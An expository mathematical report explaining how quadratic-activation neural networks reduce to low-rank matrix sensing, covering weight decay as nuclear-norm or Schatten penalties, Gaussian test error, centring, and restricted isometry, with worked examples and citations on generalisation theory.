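# Neural networks with squared activations as low-rank matrix sensing: the equivalence and what it says about generalisation

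## Background: overparameterised networks and low-rank matrix recovery

A quadratic network is a neural network with a single layer of hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Practitioners seldom use such networks, but theorists study them because the output depends on the weights only through one matrix. This turns training into matrix sensing, the problem of recovering an unknown matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, which statisticians and signal-processing researchers had already studied for other reasons. Existing theorems on how many measurements are enough bear on the question of why neural networks in general can predict well on new examples even when they have many more adjustable weights than training examples.

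### Networks, training error and test error

A one-hidden-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + … + v_pφ(w_p·x).

Each of the p hidden units forms a weighted sum w_j·x of the input coordinates and passes it through a fixed function φ, the activation. The output adds up the results with output weights v_j. The number p is the width of the network. In a quadratic network φ(z) = z², and unless stated otherwise every output weight equals one, so

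f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (w_p·x)².

The weights w_j form the rows of a p×d matrix W, and training changes only W. For example, if d = 2 and there is one hidden unit with weights (1, 2), the input (3, 1) gives (1·3 + 2·1)² = 25.

Training starts from n samples, each an input x_i with a label y_i. The training error is the average of (y_i − f(x_i))² over these samples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this error fastest. The test error is the same average over new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, and a network generalises when its test error is low. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the corresponding quantities for classification the empirical error and the true risk, and their difference the generalisation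 gap. A learner can compute only the empirical error, because the data distribution is unknown.

To study generalisation exactly, theorists choose that distribution themselves. They fix a network of width r, the teacher, feed it random inputs, and use its outputs as labels. They then train a second network of width p, the student, on these inputs and labels without giving it access to the teacher's weights. Because they know the teacher, they can compute the correct label for any new input. The student is overparameterised when it has more weights than there are samples (pd > n), and it is often also wider than the teacher.

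### The generalisation puzzle

Extra weights make the training data easier to fit. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, trained quadratic networks on 100 samples with d = 20, using labels from a teacher. The estimated chance that gradient descent reached a global minimum from every random start crossed one half at a width of about 5.5, or about 110 weights for 100 samples. They also proved a more striking result for networks whose fixed output weights include at least d positive and at least d negative ones. For almost every choice of inputs, provided n lies between d and a small constant times d², such a network can fit any labels whatever with zero error, including labels that are pure noise. (With every output weight equal to one the output can never be negative, so the standard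 quadratic network cannot do this.)

A network that can fit noise can also fit real data in ways that do not generalise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that large networks used in practice can fit noise. Standard architectures trained on a data set with random labels in place of the true ones fitted those labels easily, with test error no better than chance. The same networks, trained the same way on the true labels, did generalise. Explicit regularisation, meaning a penalty or constraint added to discourage complicated fits, sometimes helped but was neither necessary nor sufficient for a low test error.

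This undercuts the classical explanation of generalisation. Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap for all members of a class of models at once, and the bound tightens as the class becomes less flexible. If the class can fit any labels on n inputs, it contains a member with zero training error and a terrible test error. A bound that covers every member has to allow for that one, so it gives no information about the member that training finds. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014), an early study of quadratic activations, observed that extremely large networks are easy to optimise but still assumed that they would overfit. In practice many large networks do not. Some weight settings with zero training error predict well and others badly, so something in the data, the architecture or the training method has to favour the good ones.

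A popular explanation of why overparameterised networks generalise is that training prefers simple fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation relies on a classical result that does not support it. That result links the simplicity of a class of models to good generalisation. The newer accounts instead call a single fitted model simple, for example because it has a small norm, and in their critics' view no theorem links this kind of simplicity to generalisation. Quadratic networks are a good place to test this criticism, because simplicity there can mean the rank of a matrix, and matrix sensing has theorems giving conditions under which the simplest fit is also the right one. Those theorems explicitly assume that the matrix behind the data has low rank.

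### Symmetric matrices, rank and norms

A d×d matrix S is symmetric when its entry in row j, column k equals its entry in row k, column j. A number λ is an eigenvalue of S if multiplying some nonzero vector u by S scales it by λ, so that Su = λu. The vector u is called an eigenvector. A symmetric d×d matrix has d real eigenvalues, counting repeats, and one can choose perpendicular eigenvectors for them. Its rank is how many of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and its singular values are their absolute values.

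The matrix S is positive semidefinite (PSD) when it has no negative eigenvalues. Equivalently, xᵀSx, the sum of all products S_jk x_j x_k, is nonnegative for every vector x.

This report uses three measures of matrix size. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The table gives all three for two small matrices that differ in a single entry.

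| | Rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) | Rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3 and −1 | 5 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| PSD | no | yes |
| Trace | 2 | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 5 |
| Nuclear norm | 4 | 5 |

The nuclear norm of a PSD matrix equals its trace, because all its eigenvalues are nonnegative. The left-hand matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so its trace and nuclear norm differ. The nuclear norm is at least the Frobenius norm and at most √r times it, where r is the rank. So among matrices with the same Frobenius norm, those with few nonzero eigenvalues tend to have a smaller nuclear norm, which is why it can serve as a stand-in for rank.

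### Matrix sensing

In matrix sensing there is an unknown matrix S*, usually of low rank, and a list of known measurement matrices A₁, …, A_n. The data are the n numbers

y_i = ⟨A_i, S*⟩,

where the brackets mean: multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. The task is to find S* from the y_i and the A_i. If each A_i has a single one and zeros elsewhere, every measurement reveals one entry of S*, and the task is to fill in the rest. This is matrix completion, familiar from recommender systems. If A_i = xxᵀ for some vector x, the measurement equals xᵀS*x and is called a rank-one measurement, because the matrix xxᵀ has rank one.

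Recovering the true matrix S* and predicting new measurements well are closely related goals. Suppose a fresh measurement uses a matrix of independent standard normal entries. Li, Ma and Zhang (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* that the test error of an estimate S, its expected squared prediction error, is then exactly the squared Frobenius norm of S − S*.

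A 2×2 example shows most of the difficulties. Let S* be the right-hand matrix of the table, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and suppose we measure only the top-left entry, 1, and the off-diagonal entry, 2. Every matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, c) fits these data exactly. In learning theory, each is called an interpolator, and the data do not distinguish between them. Requiring rank one forces c = 4, because the determinant c − 4 must be zero. Requiring a PSD matrix instead leaves every c ≥ 4, and of these matrices, the one with the smallest trace again has c = 4.

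Minimising the nuclear norm over all symmetric matrices, PSD or not, fails to recover the low-rank matrix here. For c below 4 the nuclear norm is √(c² − 2c + 17), which is smallest at c = 1, where it equals 4. The minimiser is the left-hand matrix of the table, which has rank two and a negative eigenvalue. The nuclear norm works as a substitute for rank only when the measurements are suitable, and restricting to PSD matrices can account for much of its success.

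### Counting free parameters

A symmetric d×d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, d on the diagonal and d(d − 1)/2 above it. With that many linearly independent measurements, we can find S* by solving linear equations, without assuming anything about its rank.

A matrix of rank r has far fewer. Its r nonzero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors determine it. The eigenvectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the first leaves d − 1 free choices, the next d − 2, and so on down to d − r. Adding the r eigenvalues gives

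r + (d − 1) + … + (d − r) = rd − r(r − 1)/2.

For d = 100 and r = 5, a symmetric d × d matrix of rank r has 5 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95 = 490 degrees of freedom, compared with 5,050 for a general symmetric matrix of the same size.

In this example, n = 1,000 measurements give 1,000 linear equations in 5,050 unknowns, so the symmetric matrices that satisfy them form a space of dimension at least 4,050. A method that ignores rank is unlikely to find S* in so large a space. A method that finds low-rank solutions might, because there are about twice as many equations as a rank-5 matrix has free parameters. These counts do not guarantee that the rank-5 solution is unique or that an efficient method can find it. Generalisation needs an explanation when the number of samples is between rd − r(r − 1)/2 and d(d + 1)/2.

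Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit tests on manifolds*, found the same number while studying networks directly. They measured how many of the rd weights of a width-r network matter by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the predictions. In their numerical experiments, the count for sigmoid activations, where φ is a smooth S-shaped function, was the full rd. For squared activations it was rd − r(r − 1)/2, so 10 of the 500 weights in the example above are redundant. They offered this formula as a good fit to their experiments and did not derive it.

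### Where matrix sensing came from, and who linked it to networks

Low-rank recovery problems arose separately in several fields. In control engineering, the rank of a certain matrix measures how complicated a system must be to produce the observed behaviour, so engineers looked for the lowest-rank matrix consistent with their observations. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected. Engineers therefore minimised the trace of a PSD matrix instead of its rank, and minimising the nuclear norm extends this method to matrices that are not PSD. The nuclear norm is convex, so when it is minimised under linear constraints, every local minimum is a global minimum.

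Minimising the nuclear norm in place of the rank often worked, and Recht, Fazel and Parrilo gave the first theory of when it would in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007; journal version 2010). They proved that this method recovers the lowest-rank matrix exactly if the measurements roughly preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix, a condition known as the restricted isometry property. Measurement matrices with independent Gaussian entries satisfy it with overwhelming probability once n exceeds a constant times rd log d, which is the parameter count up to a logarithm. They adapted ideas from compressed sensing, which recovers a vector with few nonzero entries by minimising the sum of their absolute values and corresponds to the special case of diagonal matrices.

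Phase retrieval is low-rank matrix recovery with rank one. In X-ray crystallography and other kinds of imaging, detectors record the intensity of a wave but lose its phase. In the real-valued version, the unknown is a vector w in d dimensions, and each measurement gives (w·x_i)² for a known x_i, so only the sign of w·x_i is missing. A quadratic teacher with one hidden unit also outputs (w·x_i)² on input x_i. With n measurements, trying every combination of signs would take 2ⁿ attempts. *PhaseLift* (Candès, Strohmer and Voroninski, 2011) instead treats the matrix wwᵀ as the unknown, because the data are linear in its entries, and minimises the trace over PSD matrices that match the data. The paper proves that, with high probability, this recovers w up to an overall sign from on the order of d log d random measurements. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets*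 (Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis, 2021) lists other uses of low-rank recovery, including recommender systems and quantum state tomography, the reconstruction of a quantum state from repeated measurements.

Li and colleagues credit Soltanolkotabi and colleagues with pointing out the connection between matrix sensing and quadratic networks, but the idea appeared slightly earlier. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) recast the training of networks with polynomial activations as the estimation of a low-rank symmetric tensor, where a tensor is an array with any number of indices and a matrix is the two-index case. In May 2017, two months before Soltanolkotabi and colleagues posted their paper, Soltani and Hegde listed learning a network with squared activations among the applications of their recovery algorithms in *Improved Algorithms for Matrix Recovery from Rank-One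 Projections*. The tensor version is still in use. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (2025) applies it to teacher networks whose activation is any fixed power, and studies how few samples are needed to determine the tensor.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues used the connection in a proof about training. The training error of a quadratic network is a non-convex function of the weights W. They compared it with the error of a general d×d matrix on the same data, which is a convex function of the matrix, and showed that under their conditions on width and output weights, every local minimum in W corresponds to a minimum of the convex problem.

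## How a quadratic network becomes a linear function of a matrix

The weights W of a quadratic network affect its output only through the matrix S = WᵀW, and the output is a linear function of S.

### The identity

Take a single hidden unit with weight vector w. Because w·x is a number, we can write it as xᵀw or as wᵀx, and so

(w·x)² = (xᵀw)(wᵀx) = xᵀ(wwᵀ)x.

Here wwᵀ is the d×d matrix whose entry in row j, column k is the product of the j-th and k-th coordinates of w. A network with p units adds p such terms. The input x is the same in all of them, so

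(w₁·x)² + … + (w_p·x)² = xᵀ(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_pw_pᵀ)x = xᵀWᵀWx.

The last step holds because the weight vectors are the rows of W, which makes WᵀW the sum of the matrices w_jw_jᵀ. The factors x_j x_k in xᵀSx are the entries of xxᵀ, so

f(x) = xᵀSx = ⟨xxᵀ, S⟩.

Each training example is therefore a rank-one measurement of S.

For example, let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (1, 1) and x = (1, 2). The two weighted sums are 1 and 3, so the network outputs 1 + 9 = 10. The matrix w₁w₁ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and w₂w₂ᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so their sum S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The measurement matrix xxᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Multiplying S and xxᵀ entry by entry and adding the results gives the same output, 2·1 + 1·2 + 1·2 + 1·4 = 10.

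The training error is an ordinary least-squares error in the entries of S, so the network differs from linear regression on the products x_j x_k only in which matrices S it can represent. S has rank at most p, the network's width, and if the output weights are all one, S must also be PSD because xᵀSx is a sum of squares.

### Different neurons, same matrix

We can replace the two weight vectors in the example with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₂ − w₁)/√2, which are (2, 1)/√2 and (0, 1)/√2. This rotates the pair by 45 degrees, in the sense that the new vectors combine the old ones using the coefficients of a rotation. (Rotating each vector separately within the input space is a different operation and would change S.) On x = (1, 2), the squared weighted sums are now 8 and 2 instead of 1 and 9, but the total is still 10. S is also unchanged, because half of the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) plus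 half of the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

In general, let Q be any p×p rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix I. Then

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW.

Conversely, if two weight matrices of the same width give the same S, one is a rotation or reflection of the other.

The function determines S completely. Feeding in the j-th coordinate vector gives S_jj, and feeding in the sum of the j-th and k-th coordinate vectors gives S_jj + S_kk + 2S_jk. In the example, f(1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 5, so the off-diagonal entry is (5 − 2 − 1)/2 = 1. Data can therefore identify S but not the individual neurons, so a student can have zero test error even if none of its neurons resembles any of the teacher's. The exception is a network with a single unit, where w is determined up to sign.

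Rotations also explain the parameter count that Shapiro and colleagues found by experiment. A rotation of r neurons has r(r − 1)/2 free angles, and changing these angles changes the weights without changing any prediction. Subtracting the number of angles from the rd weights gives rd − r(r − 1)/2 parameters, as in their formula.

### Width is a cap on rank

Each w_jw_jᵀ has rank at most one, so a sum of p of them has rank at most p. Conversely, any PSD matrix of rank at most p is such a sum. If its nonzero eigenvalues are λ_i with orthonormal eigenvectors u_i, the weight vectors √λ_i u_i produce it, with zero weights for any remaining units. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the width as a rank constraint in a matrix problem.

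A d×d matrix cannot have rank above d, so widening the network beyond d adds no new functions, as Li and colleagues note. Counting weights can therefore be misleading. With input dimension d = 100 and width p = 1,000, the network has 100,000 weights, but 5,050 numbers describe any function it can compute. With 10,000 training samples, it is overparameterised by weight count, yet there are about two equations for each free entry of S. If the inputs are generic and the labels noiseless, solving these equations is enough to recover S.

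When the width p is less than d, the limit of rank p on S makes the least-squares problem harder. The error is still convex in S, but the set of allowed matrices is not convex. For example, two matrices of rank one usually have an average of rank two. When p ≥ d, the rank limit has no effect, so the problem over S is convex.

### Test error for Gaussian inputs

Suppose the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables and the labels come from a teacher with matrix S*, without noise. On a new input the student's error is xᵀHx, where H = S − S*. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of H, with perpendicular eigenvectors u_i of length one, and write g_i = u_i·x. The g_i are again independent standard normal variables, because rotating the axes does not change the distribution of x. In these coordinates

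xᵀHx = h₁g₁² + … + h_dg_d².

Squaring this produces terms h_i²g_i⁴ and, for i ≠ k, terms h_ih_kg_i²g_k². A standard normal variable has mean square 1 and mean fourth power 3, so the average is three times the sum of the h_i² plus the sum of h_ih_k over i ≠ k. One of the three copies of the sum of squares completes the second sum to (h₁ + … + h_d)², which leaves

E[(xᵀHx)²] = 2‖H‖²_F + (tr H)².

When the measurement matrices have independent normal entries, the expected squared error is exactly ‖H‖²_F. For the quadratic network it is 2‖H‖²_F + (tr H)². The factor 2 only changes the scale, but the trace term is a real difference. The student's error xᵀHx has mean tr H and variance 2‖H‖²_F, so the trace term is the square of the average error.

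The trace term can dominate the test error. If d = 100 and H = cI, the formula gives 200c² + 10,000c² = 10,200c². If instead half the eigenvalues of H are c and half are −c, the Frobenius norm is the same but the trace is zero, so the test error is 200c², which is 51 times smaller. When H = cI, the error on an input x is c‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is close to 100 for almost every input, so almost all of the student's predictions are off by nearly the same amount.

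### Centring

An error that is almost constant is easy to correct by adding a constant b to the output. For a fixed S, the best choice is b = −tr H, which cancels the average error and leaves a test error of 2‖H‖²_F. Another way to get the same effect is to subtract from each hidden unit its own average. For standard normal inputs the average of (w_j·x)² is ‖w_j‖², and the sum of these over all units is tr S, so the centred network computes

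xᵀSx − tr S = ⟨xxᵀ − I, S⟩.

If the teacher and student are both centred, the test error is 2‖H‖²_F, with no trace term. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani et al., 2025) uses this centred version. It divides the measurement matrices by √d and includes a factor ½ in the test error, which gives (1/d)‖S − S*‖²_F, where S and S* are also rescaled.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, describe centring as equivalent to learning a bias, the added constant b above, and say that batch or layer normalisation after the squaring can have the same effect. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs and then rescales the unit, so its first step is centring estimated from data. The comparison with layer normalisation is less convincing, because that method subtracts the average over the units for one input at a time.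 If the output simply adds up the units, it is then zero for every input.

Centring also discards information. The average of the uncentred labels estimates tr S*, and Li and colleagues suggest using it because tr S* is the one quantity their algorithm needs to know about the teacher. Centred labels average to zero whatever the teacher is, which can change how many samples are needed before only one PSD matrix fits them.

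### Weight decay is a trace penalty

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the training objective, so that solutions with large weights cost more. The squared weights in column j of W add up to S_jj, and adding over the columns gives

‖W‖²_F = tr(WᵀW) = tr S.

In the running example, the squared weights add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the diagonal of S adds up to 2 + 1 = 3. The rotated pair also gives 3 because the penalty depends on the weights only through S.

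Training a quadratic network with weight decay is therefore the same as minimising

Σᵢ (y_i − ⟨x_ix_iᵀ, S⟩)² + λ tr S

over PSD matrices S of rank at most p. The added term is the nuclear norm of S, the engineers' substitute for rank. Weight decay says nothing explicit about rank or about the number of active neurons. It has this effect because S is quadratic in the weights, so that squared weights turn into first powers of eigenvalues.

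The equivalence also shows how weight decay should change with width. Erba and colleagues divide the network's output by √p, a common choice in theory work that keeps the output at a reasonable size when p is large. With this scaling, the penalty on S is proportional to λ√p, so a network four times as wide needs half the λ for the same effect. Once λ is adjusted, the global minima have the same test error for every p ≥ d, because they correspond to the same matrix problem. Erba and colleagues then solve that problem exactly for large d.

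### Fixed signs on the output weights

If unit j has output weight a_j instead of one, the derivation of the identity goes through as before and gives

S = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_pw_pw_pᵀ.

Suppose each a_j is fixed at +1 or −1 and training changes only W. Then S = P − N, where P and N are PSD matrices formed from the units with a_j = +1 and a_j = −1 respectively. If there are at least d units of each sign, as in the noise-fitting networks of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, S can be any symmetric matrix.

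Weight decay now costs tr P + tr N, which S alone does not fix. Two units with the same weight vector and opposite signs cancel, for example, so they add nothing to the function but still add to the penalty. At a minimum of the training objective such waste cannot survive, and the relevant quantity is the smallest tr P + tr N for a given S. Erba and colleagues prove that it is the nuclear norm of S. The triangle inequality for the nuclear norm gives

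‖S‖_* = ‖P − N‖_* ≤ ‖P‖_* + ‖N‖_* = tr P + tr N,

so no split can cost less. Putting the positive eigenvalues of S into P and the negative ones, with their signs flipped, into N achieves equality. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), for instance, has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The cheapest network for it has one unit of each sign with squared lengths 3 and 1, at a total cost of 4, although its trace is 2.

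So weight decay leads to the nuclear norm for both networks, but the signed network no longer has the PSD constraint. In the 2×2 sensing example, where the data fixed every entry but one, minimising the nuclear norm recovered the rank-one matrix only with that constraint.

### Training the output weights too

In most practical networks, training also changes the output weights, and weight decay applies to both layers. The penalty is then the sum of a_j² + ‖w_j‖² over the units. Multiplying w_j by √t and dividing a_j by t, for any t > 0, leaves the function unchanged, so at a minimum of the regularised loss each unit has the scaling that minimises a_j² + ‖w_j‖².

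Let s = |a|‖w‖² be the strength of one unit, which is the absolute value of the only nonzero eigenvalue of awwᵀ. Its cost at fixed s, written as a function of a > 0, is

a² + ‖w‖² = a² + s/a.

The derivative 2a − s/a² vanishes at a = (s/2)^(1/3). Substituting this value, the first term is (s/2)^(2/3) and the second is twice as large, so the minimum cost is

3(s/2)^(2/3) ≈ 1.89 s^(2/3).

A unit with eight times the strength incurs only four times the penalty. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (Bartan and Pilanci, 2021) derives this by the same rescaling.

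It remains to go from units to eigenvalues, since many combinations of units give the same S. The sum of the 2/3 powers of the singular values satisfies its own version of the triangle inequality: for A + B it is at most the sum for A plus the sum for B. Applied to the units one by one, this shows that no combination beats one unit per eigenvector. The penalty on S is therefore proportional to

|λ₁|^(2/3) + … + |λ_d|^(2/3),

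provided the network has at least as many units as S has nonzero eigenvalues. This is the Schatten-2/3 penalty. The Schatten-q norm of a matrix is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of its singular values, so q = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and q = 1 the nuclear norm. As q falls towards zero the sum of powers approaches the rank. For q below one, however, it is no longer convex, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains.

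The exponent comes from the number of factors. A trained unit multiplies three weights, a and two copies of w, and both a and ‖w‖ grow like the cube root of s when they are balanced to minimise weight decay. Weight decay penalises their squares, so the penalty grows like s^(2/3). Networks without an activation function behave similarly. According to *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026), weight decay on a product of L weight matrices amounts to a Schatten-2/L penalty on the product, so the exponent is again 2/3 for L = 3. If the matrices are replaced by two numbers u and w, the penalty u² + w² is at least 2|uw|. Defilippis and colleagues use this to show that a linear network with one weight per coordinate in each layer reduces to the LASSO, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients.

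The 2/3 penalty favours low rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does, but it removes the convexity that made the matrix problem tractable. Bartan and Pilanci prove that training with this penalty is NP-hard in general, in the limit of a vanishing penalty. Their proof builds a data set whose inputs include the d coordinate vectors, each with label 1/d, which forces the signed strengths of the units to add up to one. Under this condition, the penalty is smallest for a single unit, if a single unit can fit the data. Deciding whether it can includes, as a special case, the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The theorem concerns worst-case inputs, so training on random inputs may still be easy. But the correspondence with convex matrix sensing does depend on how one treats the output weights. Defilippis and colleagues, for example,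 state the training problem with decay on both layers, but fix the output weights of the quadratic network at one before they map it to a matrix.

Bartan and Pilanci also show that penalising |a_j|³ + ‖w_j‖³ instead of the squares restores convexity. When a_j and w_j are scaled to minimise this penalty, both terms grow in proportion to s, so the penalty on S is again the nuclear norm, and a network with at most d units reaches the global minimum.

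### The same function with a different penalty

Because the output is linear in S, one could do without the network, compute all the products x_jx_k and fit their coefficients by linear regression. Ridge regression does this with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. It doesn't require computing the d² products explicitly, because it uses them only through the inner products ⟨xxᵀ, zzᵀ⟩ = (x·z)² between pairs of inputs x and z. Using these inner products directly gives kernel ridge regression with kernel (x·z)².

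The coefficients form a matrix S, and the fitted function is xᵀSx, as for the network, but the penalty is now ‖S‖²_F. The table compares the penalties for two PSD matrices with the same trace, leaving out constant factors.

| | One eigenvalue of 10 | Ten eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 10 |
| Decay on both trained layers (sum of 2/3 powers) | 4.6 | 10 |
| Decay on W only (nuclear norm) | 10 | 10 |
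| Kernel ridge regression (squared Frobenius norm) | 100 | 10 |

The kernel penalty is ten times as high for the rank-one matrix. More generally, it does not favour low rank, because matrices with the same Frobenius norm have the same penalty whatever their rank.

This affects how much data the kernel method needs. Its solution is always a weighted sum of the training matrices x_ix_iᵀ, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions determined by the inputs alone. When the penalty is very small and the labels have no noise, the method returns the projection of S* onto this space. For symmetric Gaussian measurement matrices, the space has no preferred direction, and the projection keeps on average a fraction n/(d(d + 1)/2) of the squared Frobenius norm of S*. With d = 100 and n = 1,000 this is about 20 per cent, whether S* has rank 1 or rank 100. Erba and colleagues make the same point about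 earlier exact results for kernel methods, in which the target matters only through the average of its squared eigenvalues, whereas under weight decay all its eigenvalues matter.

Some ways of training a quadratic network also amount to fitting a linear model on fixed features. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) compared three methods on Gaussian inputs with a quadratic target: training only the output weights and leaving W random, training the network's linear approximation around the initial weights, and training all the weights. They proved that the gap in prediction error between these methods can be arbitrarily large when the width is below d. When the width is above d, both the linear approximation and full training reach zero error.

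If W is fixed and only the output weights are trained, S can only be a combination of the p matrices w_jw_jᵀ, and reaching every symmetric matrix takes at least d(d + 1)/2 units. In the linear approximation, a change D in the initial weights W₀ changes S by W₀ᵀD + DᵀW₀. If W₀ has rank d, this change can be any symmetric matrix. If p is less than d, some inputs are perpendicular to all the initial weight vectors, and the approximate network outputs zero on them however long it trains. Without the approximation, training can move the weight vectors towards those inputs.

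## Restricted isometry and why network inputs do not provide it

A learner biased towards low-rank matrices predicts well only if the low-rank matrices that fit the training data are close to the teacher's matrix S*. In matrix sensing, the usual way to guarantee this is the restricted isometry property (RIP), which Recht and colleagues used to prove that nuclear-norm minimisation recovers low-rank matrices. Quadratic networks with Gaussian inputs do not have this property until n is on the order of d², when ordinary linear regression can already find S* whatever its rank. With far fewer samples, these networks satisfy weaker conditions that are enough for some of the same conclusions.

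### The definition and what it guarantees

Measurement matrices A₁, …, A_n satisfy RIP of rank k with constant δ, a number between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖X‖²_F ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨A_i, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²_F

for every d×d matrix X of rank at most k. Much of the theory of matrix sensing assumes it, as *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) points out.

Let X = S − S*, the difference between the student's matrix and the teacher's. If the labels have no noise, ⟨A_i, X⟩ is the student's error on sample i, so the middle expression is the training error. For Gaussian measurement matrices, ‖X‖²_F is the test error. A student of width p and a teacher of width r give an X of rank at most p + r, so RIP of rank p + r means that training and test error agree to within a factor of 1 ± δ for all students of width p at once. The bound has to cover all of them because training chooses S after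 seeing the data. It implies that a student of width p that fits every label exactly has S = S*.

When n is below d(d + 1)/2, training error cannot stay close to test error for all matrices, because some nonzero symmetric matrices have measurements that are all zero. Adding a multiple of one of them to S* leaves the training error at zero and can make the test error arbitrarily large. Training error stays close to test error only on the set of low-rank matrices, a property Li and colleagues call restricted uniform convergence. The interpolators with large test error, which cause the classical bounds to fail, all have high rank.

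Candès and Plan proved in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (2010) that Gaussian measurement matrices satisfy RIP of rank k with high probability once n exceeds a constant times kd, which removed the logarithmic factor from the bound of Recht and colleagues. No other choice of measurements can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The matrices whose nonzero entries all lie in the first k rows have rank at most k and form a space of dimension kd, so if n < kd, at least one nonzero matrix among them has all its measurements equal to zero, which violates RIP. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, put the number of measurements needed at about kd/δ², up to logarithmic factors, so halving δ takes about four times as many.

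### Why control over low-rank matrices is enough

Gradient descent does not look at the training error alone. Its steps depend on the matrix

M(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨A_i, X⟩ A_i,

which is proportional to the gradient of the training error with respect to S. For Gaussian measurements and unlimited data, M(X) = X, so each step moves S directly towards S*. With finite data, the expected squared Frobenius norm of M(X) − X is (d² + 1)/n times ‖X‖²_F. For d = 100 and n = 1,000 this is about 10‖X‖²_F, so M(X) consists mostly of noise.

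The noise does little harm because it is spread over 10,000 entries and has only a small component along any one low-rank matrix. Li and colleagues make this precise using RIP, which implies that ⟨M(X), Y⟩ differs from ⟨X, Y⟩ by at most δ‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F when X and Y both have low rank. Applying this to every Y = uvᵀ with unit vectors u and v shows that the spectral norm of M(X) − X, its largest singular value, is at most δ‖X‖_F.

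In practice the student's error is only approximately low-rank, say a low-rank matrix plus a remainder E. We can write E as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each singular value, and the noise from each is at most δ times that singular value. The total noise from E is at most δ‖E‖_*, so even a full-rank remainder adds little noise if its nuclear norm is small.

Gradient descent from small initial weights and nuclear-norm minimisation both stay close enough to low rank for this to help. With unlimited data, the iterates of gradient descent stay approximately low-rank, and on such matrices the finite-sample gradient is nearly the same as the unlimited-data gradient. The small discrepancies add up over the steps, so Li and colleagues must also show that S reaches S* before its effective rank has grown. For nuclear-norm minimisation, *Low rank matrix recovery from rank one measurements* (Kueng,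 Rauhut and Terstiege, 2014) shows that if the nuclear norm of S is no larger than that of a rank-r matrix S*, the nuclear norm of S − S* is at most 2√r times its Frobenius norm. Every matrix of rank 4r satisfies the same inequality, so the error of nuclear-norm minimisation behaves much like a matrix of rank 4r.

### The average of the measurements is wrong

For a quadratic network, A_i = x_ix_iᵀ. Even with unlimited data, M(X) is then not equal to X. Entry (j, k) of its average is the expected value of x_jx_k times the sum of all products X_ab x_a x_b. If j ≠ k, only the terms X_jk and X_kj survive, and they give 2X_jk. If j = k, the term X_jj has the fourth moment 3 and every other diagonal entry of X has weight 1, so the result is 2X_jj + tr X. Together,

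E[⟨xxᵀ, X⟩ xxᵀ] = 2X + tr(X)I,

as Chen, Chi and Goldsmith (2013), in *Exact and Stable Covariance Estimation from Quadratic Sampling via Convex Programming*, also note. Taking the inner product with X gives the test error 2‖X‖²_F + (tr X)² again.

Rescaling the measurements corrects for the factor 2 but not for the trace. Among symmetric matrices of rank k ≥ 2 with Frobenius norm one, (tr X)² ranges from 0 to k, so the average squared measurement ranges from 2 to 2 + k. The best single rescaling gives δ = k/(k + 4), which is 0.71 for k = 10, however many samples there are.

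The trace term also pushes gradient descent away from low rank. Suppose S* has r eigenvalues equal to one and the student starts close to zero, so that X is close to −S*. The push is then proportional to 2 + r along the teacher's r directions and to r along every other direction. For r = 5 these values are 7 and 5, so S grows at similar rates in all d directions.

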